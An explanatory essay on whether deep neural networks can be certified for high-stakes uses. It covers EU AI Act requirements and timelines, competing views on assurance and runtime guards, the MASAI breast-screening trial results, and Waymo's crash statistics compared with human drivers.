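The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies across industries. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery among the uses that the law treats as high-risk. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness for their purpose, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. The law mentions adversarial examples but does not set a maximum error rate or the size of the norm ball within which a system must be robust.

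It also sets requirements for human judgement in labelling data and overseeing the system. Providers must manage how people label the data, and the datasets must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

For many of the uses listed in the Act, the provider checks its own system against these requirements. If a product such as a medical device already needs an independent assessment, the same assessor also checks the AI requirements.

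The Act applies to aircraft and cars only indirectly, through the laws for their sectors. EASA presents its proposed AI specifications as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer of aircraft software would therefore deal with EASA and its detailed specifications rather than with a separate AI regulator.

The EU has since changed the timetable. The original law would have applied the high-risk requirements to the uses it lists as high-risk from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU gave the amending law final approval in June 2026.

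The amendment also exempts machinery from direct application of the Act and lets the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. For medical devices, lifts and some other products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where the sector's own law already has similar ones. This saves manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but it makes what counts as sufficient evidence depend more on the sector.

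## Can deep networks be certified for high-stakes use?

Authorities have approved some products that contain deep networks, but mostly for narrow functions where a single mistake is unlikely to kill anyone. It is harder to say whether an authority could justify approving a network that a car relies on to see pedestrians. In a 2021 review of 217 papers, Tambon and colleagues found no method for a third party to give written assurance that a machine-learning system meets its requirements. People who work on the question now take roughly three positions, and some of them fit more than one.

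### The sceptics

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby start from the classical rule that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave. They write that this is "considered infeasible for AI and ML". A self-driving car acts on a model of its surroundings built by a learned perception system. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, they argue that nobody can assure that this model is accurate.

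Bensalem and colleagues give two reasons for similar doubts: machine-learning models lack specifications, and their failures are too easy to find. They compare these models with conventional safety-critical software, for which engineers can aim at "possible perfection". A program is perfect in this sense if it will never fail in use. An assessor can't be certain that a program is perfect, but might be 99% confident after studying the design and the proofs. There is then at least a 99% chance that the program never fails, however long it runs. A low failure rate doesn't give the same assurance over long use, because a system that fails once in a million demands has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of handling ten million without failing.

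Bensalem and colleagues think it unlikely that a perfect, or possibly perfect, machine-learning model exists for any real-world application. Their doubt seems justified for networks that process camera images, which get even ordinary photographs wrong. There is less reason to doubt small networks with written requirements, such as collision-avoidance networks, because verifiers have proved that they meet many of those requirements.

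Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, is more concerned with how systems perform in practice. In *Rethinking the maturity of artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings*, Cummings warns that AI may be less capable than its promoters imagine, and that this matters most in transport and medicine. A later talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (2025), uses Californian crash data from 2022 and 2023 and covers faults in perception and planning, as well as cars struck from behind. In *Are We There Yet?*, Cummings acknowledges "impressive progress" but calls self-driving that relies on vision alone "a non-starter". That objection is to a particular design, and adding radar and laser scanners could address it.

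Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University is the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, according to *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). Since he wrote such a standard, he presumably thinks a company could make a convincing case for safety. But his *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that the industry is "declaring victory" before it has enough data on deaths, and that even a proven improvement on human crash rates wouldn't be enough for the public to accept the cars.

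### Networks in bounded roles

Kwiatkowska and Zhang accept deep networks in high-stakes systems under certain conditions. They consider provable guarantees essential for critical decisions that a system makes by itself. They also assume that proofs must be accompanied by regulated processes and someone who is accountable. Because proofs take a lot of computing time, they recommend using proofs in safety-critical and security-critical settings and suggest diagnostic methods that need less computation elsewhere. They worry about a rushed roll-out, partly because people tend to trust automation too much.

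*The Safety of Autonomy*, by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York, similarly argues that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. On this view, safety engineers still look for hazards and build an assurance case, but they must also find evidence about the learned parts.

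It is uncertain how well an assurance case can accommodate that evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that a classical case works by deduction. Its author breaks a claim such as "the aircraft control system is acceptably safe" into claims about components, and supports each with proofs and test results. Developers of modern AI discover what a system can do only after training it, and often compare it with people or older systems that nobody formally certified. They then argue that the system is "no worse than what we have now", a claim that rests on statistics. Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, but their description fits driverless cars quite well.

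### Judging by measured risk

The third position starts from the harm people cause. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* cites official figures of 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, and describes human driving as "a mass-casualty system we have normalized". Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that drivers' belief that they are more skilled than average is slowing the adoption of vehicles that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

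If that is right, waiting for proof means more deaths. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND that compared deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers now with waiting years for much safer ones. In RAND's model, earlier deployment prevented more harm.

Waymo, however, holds a qualified version of this position. It uses a safety case to decide what is "safe enough" before each release, and crash statistics to check that decision afterwards. It says the statistics are not meant to establish what is "safe enough".

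### A safety boundary or a probability

Bensalem and colleagues describe a broader split between a "binary" and a "probabilistic" view of safety. Supporters of the binary view want engineers to work out exactly what a system can and can't do. This gives a definite "safety boundary", and people who fully understand it can operate the system with confidence. Supporters of the probabilistic view ask how likely each outcome is and try to manage the remaining risk.

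In the one-number traffic light example, an engineer with the binary view would find that the network is wrong or unsure between 0.55 and 0.62, and forbid the car to rely on it there. An engineer with the probabilistic view would measure the risk as the share of real lights that fall in that range. If one in 10,000 does, the car might be acceptable as it is.

Bensalem and colleagues prefer the probabilistic view for complex systems that contain AI, and want to measure safety by the frequency of failures in observed data. They think the binary view holds mainly for traditional systems, whose behaviour is simple enough to predict. They admit that a statistical bound, like the ones they want for their monitor, is weaker than showing that no failures exist, but they consider the latter infeasible because a system's surroundings are too uncertain.

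They also suggest that the safety boundary may look blurred because AI algorithms behave non-deterministically, but this reason is less convincing. Training does involve random choices, but a finished network normally gives the same output for the same input. Its boundary is sharp, but nobody can map it in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The two views can also be combined. An authority can restrict a system to motorways below a certain speed, which is a definite boundary, and then ask how often it fails there. The remaining disagreements are about what an authority may leave to probability, and they come down to three questions.

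### Can a requirement end in human judgement?

A requirement to "brake for pedestrians" is only as precise as people's idea of a pedestrian. Bensalem and colleagues think that engineers can build conventional systems with ultra-high reliability because they have specifications to work from, and that this is unlikely for machine learning. They also call the requirement for an image detector "relatively straightforward", since an engineer can set a maximum error rate. These claims can both be true, because a limit such as "fewer than one error in 10,000" specifies the rate without defining what counts as an error.

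Suppose two teams of annotators separately label the same 100,000 street scenes, using the same instructions, and disagree on 100 of them. If each scene has one right answer, at least one team is wrong in each disagreement, so one of the teams has made at least 50 errors, or one in 2,000. Labels like these are too unreliable to show that a network errs less than once in 10,000.

Engineers can also avoid some of the judgement by checking whether anything solid is in the lane instead of identifying it, or by copying the UN's model driver to specify when a car must avoid a crash. Hu, Salay and colleagues used experiments to turn human tolerance of blur and frost into limits that a program can check. These methods cover only parts of the task, and none would enable a car to recognise a school bus with its lights flashing.

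Sceptics would have reason to soften their position if separate teams disagreed on far fewer scenes than the target error rate allows, including rare and awkward scenes, and if networks that met the resulting requirement rarely behaved unexpectedly in use. Accidents in which a network had fully met its written requirement would be evidence for the sceptics, because the requirement must have left out something that people care about. Those who judge by measured risk need less from a specification, since a crash counts as a failure however anyone labels the scene. But they still need one to know before deployment which networks will crash.

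### Must the network itself be trustworthy?

Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can assure learned perception. They propose guards and defence in depth, rather than a ban on networks in critical systems, so that safety doesn't rest on the network alone. In practice this brings them close to those who accept networks in bounded roles. Kwiatkowska and Zhang still want proofs about the network's own critical decisions, while Bensalem and colleagues want a guarantee for the network and its runtime monitor together.

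Possible perfection gives the best argument for a simple guard. Two ordinary channels may fail on the same difficult inputs, but whether a guard is perfect is a single fact about its design and doesn't vary from one input to the next. If the guard is perfect, it catches every failure of the network. If it is imperfect, the worst case is that it misses them all. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(guard is imperfect) × P(network fails).

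If a network fails once in 1,000 demands and there is 99% confidence that its guard is perfect, the chance that the system fails on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This figure combines a frequency with a degree of belief. If the guard is faulty, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 for every car in the fleet.

It is hard to find a guard simple enough to be perfect. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor isn't sufficient for self-driving cars. It proposes a small trusted base that decides whether an action is safe without trusting the main perception system, even though that system passes it the evidence. The sensors authenticate their data so that the base can detect tampering. For example, the perception system could pick out laser readings that show an empty lane, and the base would check that the readings came from the scanner and leave no gap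 big enough to hide an obstacle. Like other guards based on distance, this one would not help a car obey a red light.

Bensalem and colleagues say that engineers need only the network's average error rate if its failures are independent of those of other components. If fog affects both the camera and the braking sensor, engineers instead need an estimate of the network's chance of error on the current input, which is much harder to get.

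Records from the road could change minds about whether guards are enough. If guards caught nearly all of the network's dangerous errors over hundreds of recorded cases, it would be hard to insist that the network be trustworthy by itself. If guards and networks failed in the same scenes, people who rely on guards would need better evidence about the network. The sceptics' objection still stands for tasks such as reading traffic lights, where no simple guard exists.

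### Agreement with people, or better results?

Most of the methods in the earlier sections treat a departure from human judgement as an error, even though radiologists miss tumours, drivers crash, and two competent people may disagree about the same scan. If the purpose is to prevent deaths and injuries, counting those directly may be better. Researchers have done something like this on a large scale in breast screening and driving.

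### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial compared this practice with AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

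The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a good test here because it doesn't depend on whether the software agreed with the radiologists. The later diagnosis shows that the screening missed a cancer or that one grew quickly afterwards.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
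|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the AI-supported method was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, here 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.20, so the method passed. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. The method also saves a lot of work, which may help justify a 20% margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading, in a specialty that is short of staff.

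The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The percentages in the table imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening round anyway, and some might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the measured sensitivity. The results so far cover cancers but not deaths.

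The trial also tested the software in combination with radiologists, at least one of whom read every examination. It therefore supports using this network in this role, but gives no evidence that the network could work alone. The trial used version 1.7 of the software, Transpara, which has since been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares it with version 2.1 and finds that the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. The update looks harmless or better, but under the trial's rules it would change which women get a second reader, and the trial didn't test the effect of that change.

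### Driverless cars and human drivers

The evidence on driverless taxis comes from comparing crash rates, because no one has run a randomised trial. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The totals in the first two rows of the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

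| Type of crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The difference is too large to be luck, even with only three serious crashes. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. The comparison covers city streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

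An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller gap. It counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception to the good results. Waymo's own figures, however, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than the human benchmark, so a city's result can depend on the data and the type of crash. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers.

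### Which human driver?

The most common objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety features. Waymo says it can't produce a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. It can partly answer the objection about old cars. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

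The place matters more, since human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco and 1.95 in its benchmark for Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the one for Phoenix. The benchmarks also correct for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The size of Waymo's advantage depends on such choices, but no reasonable choice here eliminates it.

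*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman*, a podcast episode from September 2026, lists several of Koopman's other objections, including remote operators, empty cars and changing software. An empty taxi has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the count of injury crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. This is a good reply, but the help from remote staff is harder to separate from the cars' own performance, because the crash rates reflect both. Those rates might not hold if the company had fewer remote staff per car.

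The objection about software seems the strongest. Koopman writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update "potentially invalidates previous experience", and that updates may come weekly. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would make the statistics too weak. A steady record over many updates is some evidence that the company's process for checking them works. But the next update could still contain a serious fault, which would reach the whole fleet at once.

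### Too few deaths to count

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. At the national average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. That average includes drunk drivers. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* cites Koopman's rough estimate that unimpaired drivers go 200 million miles between deaths. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would need 600 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than those drivers, or about 950 million miles with one death.

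Even these sums are approximate, because companies and countries count crashes differently. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, a national total that counts the collision once shows one crash per 200 miles, although each car was in one crash per 100 miles. A company that counts every crash its cars are involved in will therefore look worse than it should when compared with such a total.

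The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but deaths might not fall if driverless cars avoided common crashes and had rare, deadly ones of their own. As further evidence, Waymo offers simulations of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. But these simulations reconstruct crashes that human drivers had, so they can't include a kind of crash that only a driverless car would have. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, sees valid reasons to expect driverless cars to be safer, such as that they won't drive drunk, but concludes that we don't yet know whether they are.

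Several hundred million more miles with few deaths should persuade the critics, particularly if the record stayed as good in snowy cities and after major updates. Supporters should change their minds if a single update caused a cluster of serious crashes, or if the advantage shrank sharply in new places.

### Mistakes that a partner can catch

Outcome figures don't show whether a network should make the same mistakes as people. If it works with a person, different mistakes can be an advantage. Suppose a radiologist and a second reader each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If the second reader is a colleague with similar training, 14 of the missed cancers might be the same ones, so the pair misses 14. If it is a network that shares only six of the radiologist's misses, the pair misses six, even though the network is no more accurate than the colleague.

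There is some evidence that AI can detect cancers that human readers miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara correctly classifies about half of interval cancers, which human readers had not flagged. Many healthy women also get high risk scores, so a radiologist still has to find the tumour. The same article describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its results. Scans with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this worked better than conventional reading. In MASAI, the radiologists could see the software's marks, which may help them but also makes them less independent of its mistakes.

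Other road users have to predict quickly what a car will do. Drivers leave room for a car that drifts in its lane because they have seen tired drivers before, but they don't expect a car to brake hard for a shadow. One of Koopman's objections is that driverless cars put others at risk by stopping or braking for no visible reason. Waymo's figures are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. Rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction in the table and make up nearly half of all injury crashes involving its cars, but this may be because human drivers are bad at keeping their distance. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when two other vehicles collide while avoiding it.

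Whether unhuman mistakes are good or bad seems to depend on whether someone can check the network's answer before anyone acts on it. A mistake can also be predictable without being human-like. If a network always fails in low sun, it makes a mistake that no person would make, but a driver who knows about the weakness can plan for it.

Researchers could test both sides of this argument. They could give radiologists one of two equally accurate networks, one that errs much as radiologists do and one that errs differently, and count the cancers missed with each network. If the network that errs differently gave no benefit, perhaps because radiologists overrule it whenever it disagrees with them, there would be little reason to value mistakes unlike our own. For cars, researchers could track the rate of rear-end crashes as driverless taxis become common in a city. If the rate fell as other drivers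 got used to the taxis, there would be less reason to want networks that err like humans. If it stayed high, and recordings showed that needless braking was the cause, there would be a good case for requiring more human-like driving even from a car that crashes less overall.
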